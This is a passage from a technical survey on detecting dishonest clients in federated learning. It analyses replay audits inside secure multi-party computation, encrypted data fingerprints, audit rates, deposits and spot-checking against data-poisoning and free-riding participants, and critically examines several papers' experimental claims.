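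That last omission is the most serious. All 100 clients ran on one MacBook and shared its processor, memory and fan, so any real measurement of the hardware would have been the same for attackers and honest clients. The Gaussian attack changes only the parameters that a client sends. If the attackers answered truthfully, they passed every question and only the filter could catch them. If the simulation made them answer wrongly, it assumed that attackers fail the questions, when the test should have measured whether they do.

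Label flipping could have changed the answers about stored data only if the attackers flipped the labels after enrolment and the hashes covered the labels as well as the images. The paper leaves both points unclear.

The filter may well account for most of the gain. In a demonstration on MNIST, poisoned updates had similarities below 0.3 and honest ones above 0.7, so the server could have separated them without asking any questions. Random parameters are also among the easiest false updates to recognise. The accuracy figures are therefore not evidence that the questions caught any attackers. Checking this would require testing each layer of the defence separately, with attackers that answer from unaltered machines.

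### An encrypted record of each file

An earlier scheme covers only stored data. The doctoral thesis *Preventing Data Poisoning Attacks in Federated Machine Learning* (Jodayree, 2023) proposes an encrypted verification key for every data file. *Preventing Image Data Poisoning Attacks in Federated Machine Learning* (Jodayree, He and Janicki, 2023) presents a version for images.

The server chooses the clients before they collect any data. It sends each one a password for that training run and a public key for encrypting messages that only the holder of the matching private key can read. Whenever the client's software stores a data file, it also writes a small key file. This contains the password, a checksum (a short code computed from the data file), and 75 randomly chosen positions in that file with the character or byte at each. The software then encrypts the key file.

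Before training, the client rechecks every data file against its key file. During training, the server can open a random selection of key files and ask the client for the characters at some of the recorded positions. If the characters do not match, the server treats the client as compromised and removes it.

The thesis is inconsistent about who can open a key file. In the main description only the server can, but the algorithm for the first recheck gives the client a decryption key. A dishonest client could use that key to find out which 75 positions to leave unchanged, though it hardly needs the key because its own software chose the positions. The client also has the password and the public key, so it could write a new key file for the altered data.

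The server could prevent that substitution by collecting each key file as soon as the client creates it. In one passage, Jodayree mentions sharing the encrypted keys at the start, but elsewhere has the client send them later, during training.

The traffic would be modest. Jodayree puts the worst case at three times the total size of the key files. If a key file takes about 800 bytes, a hospital with 2,000 images would exchange less than 5 MB with the server. Privacy is a bigger concern, because 75 bytes reveal very little about an X-ray but could be most of a short typed message.

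### What the file tests showed

Jodayree implemented the algorithm that creates a key file and the one that checks a data file against it. The check accepted an intact sample file in all 100 runs and rejected an altered file in all 100 runs. This shows that the code can compare a data file with its key file. Repeating the comparison adds little, because an intact file will match every time.

The experiments included neither the server's spot checks during training nor any federated training with an attacker, so they do not support the thesis's claim that the scheme prevents backdoor attacks.

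The thesis also gives a 0.78% chance that an attacker escapes detection. Its conclusion presents this as an experimental result, but the figure comes from a calculation. Jodayree imagines a file of 100 characters, 50 of which are in the key file, and an attacker who can alter the file without changing its checksum. If the attacker changes seven characters at random, the chance that none of them is in the key file is roughly 0.5⁷, or 0.78%. (The exact figure is 0.62%, because the attacker has to pick seven different characters.)

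Real files would rarely be so well covered, because the scheme records 75 positions regardless of the file's length. An uncompressed X-ray of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, with one byte per pixel, has about a million bytes. A backdoor trigger of 20 by 20 pixels changes 400 of them, and 75 random positions would miss the change 97% of the time.

The checksum therefore has to provide most of the protection. A strong cryptographic hash would detect even a single changed pixel, making the 75 characters almost redundant. Jodayree describes the checksum as a hash in some places and as a check on the file's size in others. A file-size check would not be enough, because painting a white square over existing pixels doesn't change the size of an uncompressed image.

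### Changes before and after enrolment

Suppose the dishonest hospital enrols 2,000 correctly labelled X-rays and relabels the pneumonia cases a week later. If the fingerprints cover the labels, either scheme can in principle detect the change, because the relabelled files no longer match their recorded fingerprints.

Neither scheme can detect labels that the hospital corrupted before it enrolled, because the first fingerprint already describes them.

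Jodayree narrows this gap by creating the record when the device stores the data. That makes some sense for a phone whose keyboard software saves what the user types, although the user can still type nonsense on purpose. It helps less with X-rays, which people may have labelled years before the federation existed.

Which later changes FedChallenger can detect also depends on what the server asked at enrolment, because the server can check only the answers it stored. If it asked for the hashes of 50 images out of 2,000, the hospital knows which 50 and can alter the other 1,950 without failing the check.

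A server could collect a hash of every record, so that the hospital would not know which images the server was going to check. At 32 bytes each, 2,000 hashes would take up only 64 kB. If the hospital had altered 100 of the 2,000 images, 20 random checks would include at least one altered image about 64% of the time, and 60 checks about 96% of the time.

Those figures assume that the hospital computes each hash afresh from the files it trains on, but nothing forces it to. Unlike a login challenge, which needs a new response each time, a given question here always has the same answer, so the hospital can save the hashes it reported at enrolment and repeat them whenever the server requests them. It can also keep the original images in one folder for answering questions and train on altered copies in another, much as attackers evaded the gradient audit by answering on an untouched copy of the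 model.

Questions about hardware have the same weakness. The server doesn't measure the hospital's processor speed itself but gets the number from software on the hospital's computer, and whoever controls that computer can make the software return any number. Encrypting the message stops outsiders from reading or changing it on the way, but doesn't make the number true. Reports signed by a security chip would be harder to fake.

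These checks are more useful when the client is honest and someone else is the attacker. If malware altered X-rays on a hospital's storage system but left the software that answers the server alone, the next hash comparison would reveal the damage. It would also reveal data corrupted by a failing disk. If a thief used the hospital's stolen key from another computer, questions about the hardware might expose the switch, unless the thief knew the expected answers.

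## Recomputing a sample of the client's own training steps

A client can prepare its answers about stored files in advance, and it can answer a probe on the server's data regardless of what update it sends. A replay audit makes cheating harder because an auditor recomputes the gradient used to produce the update.

The auditor already has the model, and the training rules can fix the settings, as they do for a probe task. The batch that produced the gradient is harder to get because, in the hospital example, it consists of private X-rays.

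### Proof-of-learning and its need for the data

Replay predates its use in federated learning. *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (2020) describes a trainer that commits to its intermediate states using a hash tree. A verifier then chooses some of the steps and recomputes them. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, developed the version that later papers usually cite. They wanted to let a company prove that it had trained a model it claimed to own, and to let a model's owner check the work of hired workers.

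In proof-of-learning, the trainer saves the parameters every *k* steps and records which examples went into each batch. The verifier loads one saved set of parameters, repeats the next *k* steps and checks that the distance between the result and the next saved set is within a tolerance calibrated beforehand. To save work, the verifier replays only the intervals in which the parameters changed most during each pass through the data. Later work such as *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) cast doubt on the method's security. According to *SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026), an attacker can construct records that pass verification with less effort than honest training takes.

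Nguyen and colleagues nevertheless kept replay in their own system, which lets scientists check one another's training runs. They also tried to detect false runs from gradient statistics alone. When fabricated runs copied the statistics of genuine training, every detector they tested scored them as no more unusual than honest runs, and only recomputation exposed them.

For hospitals, the drawback of proof-of-learning is that the verifier needs the data. Jia and colleagues let a trainer with private data publish only signatures of its records at first, but the trainer must hand over the records once the verifier wants to replay a batch. *Verde* describes a referee who finds the first step where two trainers' results differ. This method requires a second trainer with the same data.

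### How OPFL audits a step

In OPFL, a preprint of September 2026, Su and colleagues replay the training step inside secure multi-party computation (MPC), a family of cryptographic methods that let several parties compute a result from data none of them can see. In a simple version, a hospital splits the pixel value 7 into three random-looking shares, such as 52, 81 and 74, and gives one to each of three committee members. A single share reveals nothing about the pixel. The shares add up to 207, and the members keep only the last two digits of any sum, which gives 7. To add two hidden values, each member adds its own shares. To multiply them, the members must also exchange masked numbers. A neural network consists largely of multiplications, so running it in MPC is far slower than ordinary computation.

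An audit works as follows:

1. Before training, each client locks up a deposit and publishes a commitment to its training inputs. It hashes each input together with a secret random number and combines the hashes into one short value. The random number prevents outsiders from guessing an input and testing the guess against its hash.
2. In each round, the client computes a gradient on its committed batch and publishes a hash of that gradient, again mixed with a random number. It then sends the committee shares of the gradient.
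3. The committee checks, inside MPC, that every gradient matches its published hash.
4. A random draw selects some clients for replay. Each of them also sends shares of its batch. The committee confirms that the batch belongs to the committed data, recomputes the gradient inside MPC and compares it with the client's.
5. The committee passes the shares of the accepted gradients on for aggregation. It excludes any client that fails, and that client also faces a penalty from its deposit.

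The last step ties the test to the update, because the client submits its gradient only once and the committee checks the same numbers that change the shared model. The dishonest hospital could send an invented update only by committing to it as its gradient, and a replay of its batch would then produce a different one. The committee learns only whether the client passed.

### Why the commitment comes before the draw

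Suppose the hospitals train for 1,000 rounds and the committee plans to replay ten of each hospital's steps. If the dishonest hospital knew which ten, it could train properly in those rounds and send invented updates in the other 990. Even if it didn't know them in advance, it could do the honest calculation only in those rounds if the committee announced each audit before the hospital had committed to its gradient.

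When the commitment comes first, the hospital has to decide whether to cheat before it knows whether its work will be checked. *Secure Distributed Training at Scale* (Gorbunov, Borzunov and colleagues, 2021) uses the same order for volunteers who pool their computers. Participants broadcast hashes of their gradients and then jointly generate a random number that no attacker can predict or influence. That number determines whose gradient a validator will recompute. If a validator accuses someone, all the other participants repeat the calculation and ban whichever of the two, accuser or accused, was wrong. This works because every participant has access to all the training data, which would not be true of the hospitals.

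*OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026), an earlier system for companies that outsource their training, selects the steps to audit with a random number computed from the trainer's commitments and a public random value that appears only after the trainer has committed, such as the hash of a later blockchain block. If the selection depended on the commitments alone, a cheating trainer could keep making harmless changes to them until it missed every falsified step. With 100 falsified steps out of 1,000 and ten audits, about 35% of selections would miss them all, so the trainer would need only about three attempts on average.

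Nguyen and colleagues calculate that if a trainer fabricates a fraction *s* of its segments and the verifier replays *k* randomly drawn segments, the chance of catching it is at least 1 − (1 − *s*)^*k*. This holds only if the draws stay hidden until the trainer has committed the whole run. In federated learning, however, the draws have to continue throughout training, because the committee must decide in every round which updates to accept. A hospital that knew it would face exactly ten audits could cheat freely after the tenth. A separate random draw in every round avoids this, since the hospital can't use past audits to predict future ones.

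### When two gradients count as the same

A GPU and an MPC system represent numbers differently, so an honest gradient and its replay never match exactly. Su and colleagues therefore run some honest training steps both ways before training begins and measure the differences. If G_j is the client's value for the *j*-th number in the gradient and M_j is the committee's, the absolute and relative differences are

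Δ_j = |G_j − M_j|

R_j = Δ_j / (max(|G_j|, |M_j|) + ε)

where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero.

A gradient can contain hundreds of thousands of numbers, so the committee doesn't set a tolerance for each. It looks at 21 percentiles of the differences, from the 2nd to the 98th. Let Q_s(p) be the *p*-th percentile of the absolute differences in calibration step *s*. The tolerance for that percentile is the highest value from any calibration step, multiplied by a safety factor α:

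B(p) = α × max_s Q_s(p)

The committee calculates tolerances for the relative differences in the same way, and one more for the largest absolute difference anywhere in the gradient. Su and colleagues call the full set of tolerances the boundary. A gradient passes only if all 42 percentiles and the largest difference are within their limits. The safety factors in the attack tests ranged from 3 to 6.

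Here is a made-up example with five numbers that uses only the median and the largest difference. Suppose the highest values during calibration were 0.0014 for the median absolute difference, 1% for the median relative difference and 0.004 for the largest difference. With a safety factor of 3, the limits are 0.0042, 3% and 0.012. In an audited round, the replay gives

(0.500, −0.200, 0.100, 0.050, −0.300)

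An honest client submitted (0.501, −0.202, 0.101, 0.049, −0.296). A dishonest client submitted the same numbers but changed the last to −0.250.

| | Median absolute difference | Median relative difference | Largest difference | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit | 0.0042 | 3% | 0.012 | |
| Honest gradient | 0.001 | 1% | 0.004 | Accepted |
| Altered gradient | 0.001 | 1% | 0.050 | Rejected |

The medians are identical because four of the five numbers are honest. Only the limit on the largest difference catches the change.

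Proof-of-learning compares parameters and reduces the comparison to one distance. Su and colleagues argue against both choices in their work on OVIG, because clipping or scaling an update can shrink a deviation before it reaches the parameters, and one overall distance can hide a change to a small group of numbers. In their tests, an adaptive attack got past proof-of-learning even when the verifier replayed single steps.

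### Tests against attackers

Su and colleagues tested OPFL on three models. LeNet, a small image-recognition network with 431,000 parameters, learned to classify images of clothing and handwritten digits. The other two were language models, BERT-Base with 110 million parameters and a version of Qwen3 with 600 million. In the language models, they trained only small matrices added to the last two layers.

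For each model they took 2,000 training steps and attacked a random 20% of them in four ways:

- The client reused an old gradient and computed a new one only every second, fifth or tenth step.
- It reversed the gradient's sign, and in some runs also halved or doubled its size.
- It computed the gradient with a false label.
- It multiplied the gradient by five or ten.

No attack succeeded, and the committee rejected no honest steps. Su and colleagues count an attack as successful only if it passes the audit and has its intended harmful effect, so some false gradients may have passed the audit without having that effect.

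These tests assume that the committee audits every attacked step, so they measure only how well it can tell a false gradient from an honest one during an audit. With an audit rate of 1%, a client that falsifies a single step escapes detection 99% of the time, even if the comparison is perfect.

A harder test used an attacker that knew the boundary and the result of the replay. The attacker added a disturbance between 0.01 and 10 times the size of the honest gradient. It then adjusted the disturbance's direction over 20 small steps to find one that turned a correct prediction into a wrong one and still passed the check. The researchers tried this on 200 cases per model. They also ran the same kind of attack against simplified versions of four published rules that limit a gradient's size or its distance from a reference gradient. The table gives the highest success rate across all disturbance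 sizes.

| Model | No check | Four size or distance rules | OPFL |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 100% | 89.5–99.5% | 0% |
| BERT-Base | 90% | 32–37.5% | 0% |
| Qwen3 | 35% | 7–32% | 0% |

The size rules do badly because an honest gradient can be large, so they have to accept a wide range of updates, including many an attacker could use. A replay accepts only updates that match the recomputed result to within numerical differences. The results are good evidence that replay is the stricter check, although no successful attacks in 200 cases is still compatible with a true success rate of up to about 1.5%.

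Each case also covers only one step. Disturbances of 1% changed no predictions in any of the models, even without a check, so a deviation small enough to be mistaken for numerical differences may well be harmless in a single step. But a client could push in the same direction for hundreds of rounds, and the experiments do not measure the cumulative effect. Su and colleagues say OVIG is meant to detect only deviations that produce a gradient difference beyond the boundary.

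### Flipped labels and poisoned data

Su and colleagues say OPFL does not prevent data poisoning, but the result for false labels seems to contradict this, because label flipping is a standard form of data poisoning.

The committee replays each step on the data to which the client committed, so it can detect false labels only if the dishonest hospital starts using them after committing to correctly labelled X-rays. The replay then uses the correct labels and produces a different gradient from the hospital's. If the hospital relabels the X-rays before the commitment, the replay uses the same false labels and the hospital passes.

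Su and colleagues do not state when their simulated client flipped the labels. They describe replacing the label while keeping the model and the input the same, and the replay can only have produced a different result if it used the original label. In effect, the client therefore changed the labels after the commitment. Such a client no longer runs the prescribed training on its registered data, so the attack that OPFL stopped was a form of model poisoning.

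A client with no genuine data could exploit the same gap by committing to random images with random labels and training on them as instructed. It would pass every audit. An earlier scheme, from *TEE-based Selective Testing of Local Workers in Federated Learning Systems* (Zhang and Muhr, 2021), narrows the gap by requiring an authorised person's digital signature on each record. The signature covers the label, so nobody can relabel an X-ray without invalidating the signature. This would help if an outside body signed the records, but a dishonest hospital whose own doctors hold the signing keys could sign false labels.

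Zhang and Muhr also avoid MPC. Their auditor is a program in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of the client's own processor that the client cannot interfere with. The client commits to the results of each stage of the calculation, and the program then repeats a few randomly chosen operations, as few as two per stage. In a test on one network layer, this check took 0.36 milliseconds, compared with 77 for running the whole layer in the protected part. The client's own work rose from 74 to 85 milliseconds. However, the scheme is designed for clients that cheat to save money. A saboteur could alter one operation in a thousand, and checking two operations would catch the change only 0.2% of the time.

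### How much calibration the boundary needs

If the verifier calibrates on too few steps, honest clients fail. Su and colleagues showed this with BERT. They calibrated the boundary on short inputs from one dataset, froze it, and counted how many honest steps it would reject in that setting and three others:

| Calibration steps | Same setting | Inputs up to twice as long | Different dataset | Different GPU |
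|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.33% | 32.4% | 0.1% | 2% |
| 50 | 0% | 4.1% | 0% | 0% |
| 100 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A hundred steps were also enough for LeNet and Qwen3. The different GPU was an NVIDIA RTX A4500, used in place of an NVIDIA RTX 4090.

OVIG covers more hardware, with ten types of GPU including one from AMD, but it compares GPUs with one another and not with MPC. Su and colleagues found that changing the GPU caused no false rejections, but changing the data sometimes did. Even with a safety factor of 3, a boundary calibrated on mathematics problems rejected 1.1% of honest work on general instructions, while one calibrated on general instructions rejected no honest work on mathematics problems.

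The verifier calibrates the boundary but cannot see the hospitals' images. If it uses only X-rays of adults, the hospital that treats children may face the most false alarms because its patients are the most unusual. Calibrating on varied images would probably reduce this risk.

### What sampling saves

Su and colleagues estimated OPFL's running time for five clients that train a LeNet with only 61,700 parameters for 1,000 rounds, using one image per step. Replaying all 5,000 steps inside MPC would take about 1,920 seconds, or 0.38 seconds per step. Auditing 1% of the steps would take 19.5 seconds, which is 98.6 times faster, mostly because far fewer steps are replayed.

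Su and colleagues also report a 625.5-fold advantage over a system based on zero-knowledge proofs, which let a client prove that it did a calculation without revealing its data. But the proofs cover all 5,000 steps, while the audits cover about 50. If the committee replayed every step, MPC would be only about six times faster than the proofs. The paper presents the comparison as a cost analysis rather than a strict speedup because the team extrapolated the proof times from another paper and estimated the MPC times from their own implementation on different hardware.

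The times exclude communication, commitments and calibration. Excluding the commitments probably makes the saving look larger than it is, because the committee has to check the hash of every gradient inside MPC, whether or not it audits the step. The published times increase linearly with the audit rate and leave only about 0.3 seconds for work that doesn't depend on it. That is less than 60 microseconds per gradient, and hashing a gradient's 61,700 numbers inside MPC would almost certainly take longer. A real federation would therefore probably save less than the 98.6-fold figure suggests. Su and colleagues don't report these times for BERT or Qwen3, where each replay would involve a far larger network.

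### The committee and the single training step

OPFL moves much of the trust from the clients to the committee. The paper's introduction assumes that most committee members are honest, but its list of assumptions is stricter, requiring members to follow the MPC protocol and any corrupt ones to be too few to uncover the data. The implementation uses three parties that may be curious about the data but follow every instruction. The experiments therefore do not show what would happen if a member falsified its part of a replay, perhaps to make an honest hospital fail. Su and colleagues leave choosing and paying the committee to existing methods.

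OPFL also assumes that each client takes only one training step per round, whereas each hospital in the example takes 40. Su and colleagues say that the method extends to several steps if the client commits to the parameters after each one, but they do not test this. The committee could then replay one of the 40 steps, but it would usually miss a hospital that had falsified only one.

The committee could instead replay the whole round from w_t and compare the result with the parameters the hospital claims to have reached. In OVIG, Su and colleagues replay whole intervals this way, and their adaptive attack failed even when the intervals were 2,000 steps long. But both sides computed on GPUs, and the auditors could see the data. Inside MPC, replaying the training on the hospital's 2,000 images would take about 13 minutes at 0.38 seconds each, even for the tiny LeNet. The differences between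 the GPU and MPC results could also grow over the 40 steps, so the committee might have to loosen the boundary to avoid rejecting honest hospitals.

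## How often to test, what to announce and how to act on a failure

Replaying a training step inside MPC takes far longer than the step itself, so a federation can replay only a few. It therefore has to choose an audit rate, the probability that it tests a given client in a given round. This rate determines how long a cheating client is likely to go undetected and how large a penalty must be to make cheating unprofitable.

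### How long a cheating client lasts

Suppose the server tests each hospital with probability *p* in every round, and a test always exposes cheating. A hospital that cheats in one round escapes with probability 1 − p. To get through *k* cheating rounds it has to escape every time, so the chance that the server catches it at least once is

1 − (1 − p)^k

At an audit rate of 1%, which Su and colleagues used in their cost estimate for OPFL, the server has a 50% chance of catching a hospital after it has cheated in 69 rounds and a 95% chance after 299. Honest rounds don't count towards these totals, so if a hospital cheats in one round out of ten, the server needs almost 3,000 rounds to reach a 95% chance. If the test detects cheating only 90% of the time, the effective audit rate falls to 0.9%, and a 95% chance requires 332 cheating rounds instead of 299.

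An auditor may instead examine a finished record. Suppose a client has committed to 100 training steps, five of them false, and the auditor replays 20 different steps chosen at random. The first false step is outside the sample with probability 80/100. If it is, the second is outside with probability 79/99, and so on. The chance of missing all five is

(80/100) × (79/99) × (78/98) × (77/97) × (76/96) ≈ 0.32

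The auditor could also replay the 20 steps as two blocks of ten consecutive steps, which is simpler but riskier. If the client put all five false steps in the same block, the auditor would miss them 80% of the time. Spreading them across five blocks would lower that to 22%, but the client decides where to put them. In *Trusting What You Cannot See*, a paper on auditing cloud companies that adapt language models for customers, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also point out that smaller blocks give a better chance of detection at the same sampling rate.

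### How large a deposit has to be

To see how large the deposits in OPFL should be, let *g* be a client's gain from cheating in one round. With probability 1 − p the server doesn't test the client, which keeps *g*. With probability *p* the server catches the client, cancels the gain and takes the deposit *D*. Cheating loses money on average if (1 − p)g is less than pD, which means

D > g(1 − p)/p

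At an audit rate of 1%, the deposit has to exceed 99*g*, because a client that cheats in every round gains *g* 99 times on average before the server catches it.

| Audit rate | Cheating rounds for a 50% chance of detection | Cheating rounds for a 95% chance | Deposit must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69 | 299 | 99*g* |
| 5% | 14 | 59 | 19*g* |
| 10% | 7 | 29 | 9*g* |
| 20% | 4 | 14 | 4*g* |
| 50% | 1 | 5 | *g* |

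The server can't always cancel the gain. A client that skips the training keeps the computing time it saved even when caught, so the deposit has to exceed *g*/*p*, or 100*g* when *p* is 1%.

*Incentivizing Outsourced Computation* (Belenkiy, Chase and colleagues, 2008) derives the ratio (1 − p)/p for an employer who pays strangers to run computations on their own machines. The employer gives work only to people with enough credit to pay the fine, so a low audit rate, which requires a larger fine, can shut out people with little money. A small clinic might likewise be unable to afford a deposit of 99*g*.

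In their model, *p* also depends on how easily a lazy worker can guess the answer. If the employer checks a fraction *c* of results and the worker guesses correctly with probability *q*, then p = c(1 − q). A volunteer checking radio recordings for signs of alien life can answer "no" every time and almost never be wrong. With *c* at 1% and *q* at 90%, *p* is only 0.1%, and the fine has to be 999 times the reward. Belenkiy and colleagues therefore also have the worker return a hash of its intermediate results, which it cannot guess.

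A client can't guess a gradient, but it can pass a loose test without computing one. *Tokenized Reward Systems for Federated Learning* (2026) compares a scheme that pays clients according to the quality of their updates with a more private version that reveals only whether an update passed a fixed threshold. Late in training, random noise regularly passed the threshold and earned as much as an honest update.

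The threat of exclusion can partly replace a deposit if a hospital values its place in the federation. *Enabling Long-Term Cooperation in Cross-Silo Federated Learning* (2021) models organisations that play the same game repeatedly, with no final round, and punish those that stop contributing. In simulations, this reduced the number of free-riders by up to 99.3%.

The threat of exclusion weakens as a federation with a fixed number of rounds nears its end. If ten rounds are left and each is worth *b* to a hospital, the hospital loses at most 10*b* by being excluded. At an audit rate of 1%, its expected loss from cheating once is at most 0.1*b*. The server could hold a cash deposit until training is over, or test more often in the last rounds.

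### Free-riders and saboteurs

A free-rider saves little each round. If a round of training costs a hospital €5 in electricity and computer time, a deposit of just over €500 makes skipping the training unprofitable at an audit rate of 1%. The hospital would have to cheat for hundreds of rounds to save a worthwhile sum, and the server would probably catch it before then.

An outsider trying to plant a backdoor may need only one accepted update, and a server that audits 1% of updates will almost always miss it. If the backdoor is worth €1 million to the attacker, the deposit would have to exceed €99 million to deter the attacker. An attacker that has broken into an honest hospital's computers risks the hospital's deposit rather than its own money. To have a 95% chance of catching a single false update, the server would have to test 95% of all updates.

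Some early researchers on paid computing acknowledged this limit. Golle and Stubblebine assume in *Distributed Computing with Payout* that participants want financial gain, although their scheme also tries to make disruption expensive. In an email quoted by The New York Times, Golle warned that a single talented or lucky hacker could ruin a distributed computation.

Belenkiy and colleagues calculate how much harm a malicious worker can do if it only has to avoid running out of credit. They write the fine as d/p times the reward, where *d* measures how severe it is. On average, such a worker can return false results at most

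1/(p + d)

of the time. For the basic fine, *d* is 1 − p, which makes this limit 1. A saboteur that doesn't mind earning nothing can therefore return false results every time. With *p* at 1% and *d* at 5, the fine is 500 times the reward and the limit falls to about 20%. That is a real improvement for a project that can tolerate some errors, but it still leaves far more opportunities than a backdoor may need.

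*A Bayesian Incentive Mechanism for Poison-Resilient Federated Learning* (Commey, Sarpong and colleagues, 2025) describes a payment scheme meant to discourage poisoning. Training costs each client 2 units. The server tests the resulting model on 200 private examples and pays 10 units if its loss is below a threshold. Otherwise it pays nothing and discards the update. A client that trains honestly and passes therefore gains 8 units, while one that flips its labels and fails loses 2. In an experiment with 100 clients, half of them flipping labels, the shared model recognised 96.7% of handwritten digits correctly, compared with 43.5% under plain averaging.

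The simulated attackers flipped their labels regardless of what they earned, so the experiment doesn't show that the payments deterred anyone. The improvement came from discarding the attackers' updates. The proof that poisoning is unprofitable covers only attacks that significantly increase the loss on clean data. A backdoor that leaves this loss almost unchanged would earn its sender the same 8 units as honest work.

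A free-rider could do even better by returning the server's model unchanged. It would pass whenever that model's loss was below the threshold, and would keep all 10 units. The threshold of 2.5 also looks very lenient. If the loss is the usual cross-entropy, a model that gives all ten digits equal probability scores about 2.3 and passes.

### Planted tasks in volunteer computing

Penalties work best if clients can't predict when the server will test them. Volunteer projects, which divide a large computation among strangers' computers, can hide tests among ordinary tasks. *Uncheatable Distributed Computations* (Golle and Mironov, 2001) proposed planting ringers, which are answers the organiser has already worked out.

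Suppose a project is searching for a secret key by trying every possibility, and a volunteer has to search one million keys. The organiser secretly picks five keys from that range and runs each through the function the volunteer will use. The organiser then puts the five outputs in a list with the real target and asks the volunteer for every key that produces any value on the list. The function is easy to compute but hard to reverse, so the volunteer has to search the range to find the keys.

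A volunteer that searches only half the range finds all five ringers with probability (1/2)^5, or about 3%. One that searches 90% finds them all 59% of the time, so catching small omissions takes more ringers. The organiser also has to hide how many ringers are in the range, or the volunteer could stop after finding the last one.

In spot-checking, which Sarmenta introduced in *Sabotage-Tolerance Mechanisms for Volunteer Computing Systems* (2001), the organiser checks each result with probability *q*. If a check finds a wrong result, the organiser bans the worker, discards everything the worker has submitted and has others redo the work. The method doesn't require the work to be a search problem.

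A saboteur can respond by submitting false results only some of the time. If it falsifies a fraction *s* of its *n* results, it survives with probability (1 − qs)^n. The best choice for the saboteur is to set *s* to about 1/(qn). If a fraction *f* of all workers are saboteurs, the share of false results that the project accepts is then at most roughly

(1/(qne)) × f/(1 − f)

where *e* is about 2.718, according to Sarmenta, in *Studying Sabotage-Tolerance Mechanisms through Web-based Parallel Parametric Analysis and Monte Carlo Simulation*. With a check rate of 10%, 50 tasks per worker and 20% saboteurs, the bound is 1.8%. The checks slow the project by only about 11%.

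This protection depends on keeping banned workers out. If a saboteur can leave after *l* tasks and rejoin under a new name, the bound becomes f/(ql). If it leaves after ten tasks, the bound is 20%, which no longer guarantees any improvement over having no checks. Phones in a cross-device federation could present the same problem, but named hospitals can't easily rejoin as someone else.

Sarmenta also combined spot-checks with voting, in which several workers do the same task. In simulations with 20% saboteurs, the combination reduced the error rate to about one in a million while making the computation around three times slower. Voting alone would have made it more than 32 times slower. The hospitals can't vote on a gradient, because each has X-rays the others aren't allowed to see.

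Discarding a cheat's earlier work is also harder in federated learning. The server can subtract an old false update from the model, but the honest hospitals have since computed their own updates from a model that included it. To remove all of its influence, the server would have to return to a version saved before the first false update and repeat the later rounds. At an audit rate of 1%, a hospital that cheats in every round contributes 99 false updates on average before the server catches it, so the server could have to repeat a large part of the training.

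### What to tell clients about the tests

In *FLET*, Guo, Wang and colleagues (2026) use hidden tests to discourage free-riding in federated learning. The server generates test tasks from reference datasets, mixes them with real training tasks and fines clients it catches free-riding. They model this as a game in which only the server knows which tasks are tests. They also let the server reveal task requirements strategically, to mislead free-riders and influence how clients behave.

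They identify equilibria, which are combinations of strategies in which neither side can do better by changing only its own, given what it believes about the hidden task type. In some equilibria each side makes a definite choice, and in others it chooses at random. They propose an algorithm that guides both sides towards these strategies. In their experiments, the system suppressed free-riding and left both the server and the participants better off.

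A much simpler game with invented numbers shows why each side might randomise. Suppose a client saves 2 units by skipping its training but is fined 50 if the server tests it. The client breaks even if the server tests it 4% of the time. Each test costs the server 5 units, and the server loses 100 if it fails to test a free-rider, so testing is worthwhile only if the server expects more than 5% of clients to cheat.

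If the server never tested, every client would cheat, and if no client cheated, the server would stop testing. The equilibrium is therefore at the two break-even points, where the server tests 4% of the time and 5% of clients cheat. The server loses 5 units per client on average, assuming it doesn't keep the fines. A larger fine would let the server test less often, but 5% of clients would still cheat.

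The server can do much better by announcing an audit rate and keeping to it. At a rate of 5%, skipping training saves a client 2 units but costs it 2.5 in expected fines, so a client that cares only about money has no reason to cheat. The tests cost the server 0.25 units per client. This works only if clients believe the announcement. A public random draw, like the one in OVIG, would let them verify that the server is testing as often as it promised.

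*Gaming and Cooperation in Federated Learning* (2025) similarly treats evaluation rules, disclosure, rewards and penalties, and the capacity to audit as one system that influences what clients do. It would make sense for a federation of hospitals to publish the audit rate, the tolerance and the penalties. Honest hospitals need the tolerance to test their own machines, and OPFL's comparison worked even against an attacker that knew the boundary. Only the draw has to stay secret until the hospitals have committed to their work, as in the cloud audits that Jin and colleagues describe.

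Misleading clients, as FLET does, is riskier when the organisations involved expect to work together for years. If a hospital learned that the server had misled it about one task, it might also doubt the published audit rate.

### Why tests are harder to hide in federated learning

The organiser of a volunteer computing project supplies all the work, so a planted task can look exactly like an ordinary one. But in federated learning, a hospital ordinarily trains on its own X-rays, so if the server sends it 16 unfamiliar images and requests a gradient, the hospital knows it is being tested.

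FLET takes its test tasks from reference datasets, so how well the server can disguise them probably depends on how much the real tasks rely on data that only the client has. The server could require every hospital to process a batch of server data each round, as Kuehne-Schlinkert's audit does. Hospitals would then have no untested rounds to exploit, but they would still know which part of their work the server could check.

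A replay audit needs no disguise, because it tests an ordinary training step chosen by random draw only after the client has completed it. Replay is therefore the closest equivalent of a planted task for work on private data, although it takes much more effort than preparing a ringer.

### How many accusations are correct

Frequent testing also produces more false accusations. Suppose a federation has 1,000 clients, ten of them dishonest, and its test catches 90% of dishonest clients but wrongly flags 1% of honest ones. On average, nine dishonest clients and 9.9 of the 990 honest ones fail, so only about 48% of accusations are correct.

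Dishonest hospitals are rare in this example, so even a low false alarm rate produces as many wrong accusations as right ones. If one hospital in twenty were dishonest, about 83% of the same test's accusations would be correct.

The server could require two failures before it accuses anyone. If the two results are independent, an average of 8.1 dishonest clients and about 0.1 honest ones fail both times, so about 99% of accusations are correct. However, the server catches 81% of dishonest clients instead of 90%.

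The results of the test and retest may not be independent, because an honest client's hardware or software may differ from the server's in the same way every time. If this causes all 9.9 false alarms, the same honest clients fail the retest, and only 8.1 of 18 accusations (45%) are correct, which is slightly worse than with a single test. If half the false alarms are persistent and half are random, about 62% of accusations are correct.

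Belenkiy and colleagues mention a volunteer who wrote an "optimized" program for SETI@home, a project that searches radio signals for signs of alien life. Its outputs looked genuine, but the official program couldn't reproduce them. A hospital that installed a faster numerical library might look equally suspicious, even if the server repeated the test many times.

Even random false alarms add up over a long training run. At an audit rate of 1%, a hospital faces about ten tests in 1,000 rounds. If each test has a 1% chance of a false alarm, an honest hospital has about a 9.5% chance of failing at least once. A server that expelled hospitals after one failure would lose about two of the nineteen honest ones, and each would forfeit a deposit worth at least the gain from 99 rounds of cheating.

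### Acting on a failed test

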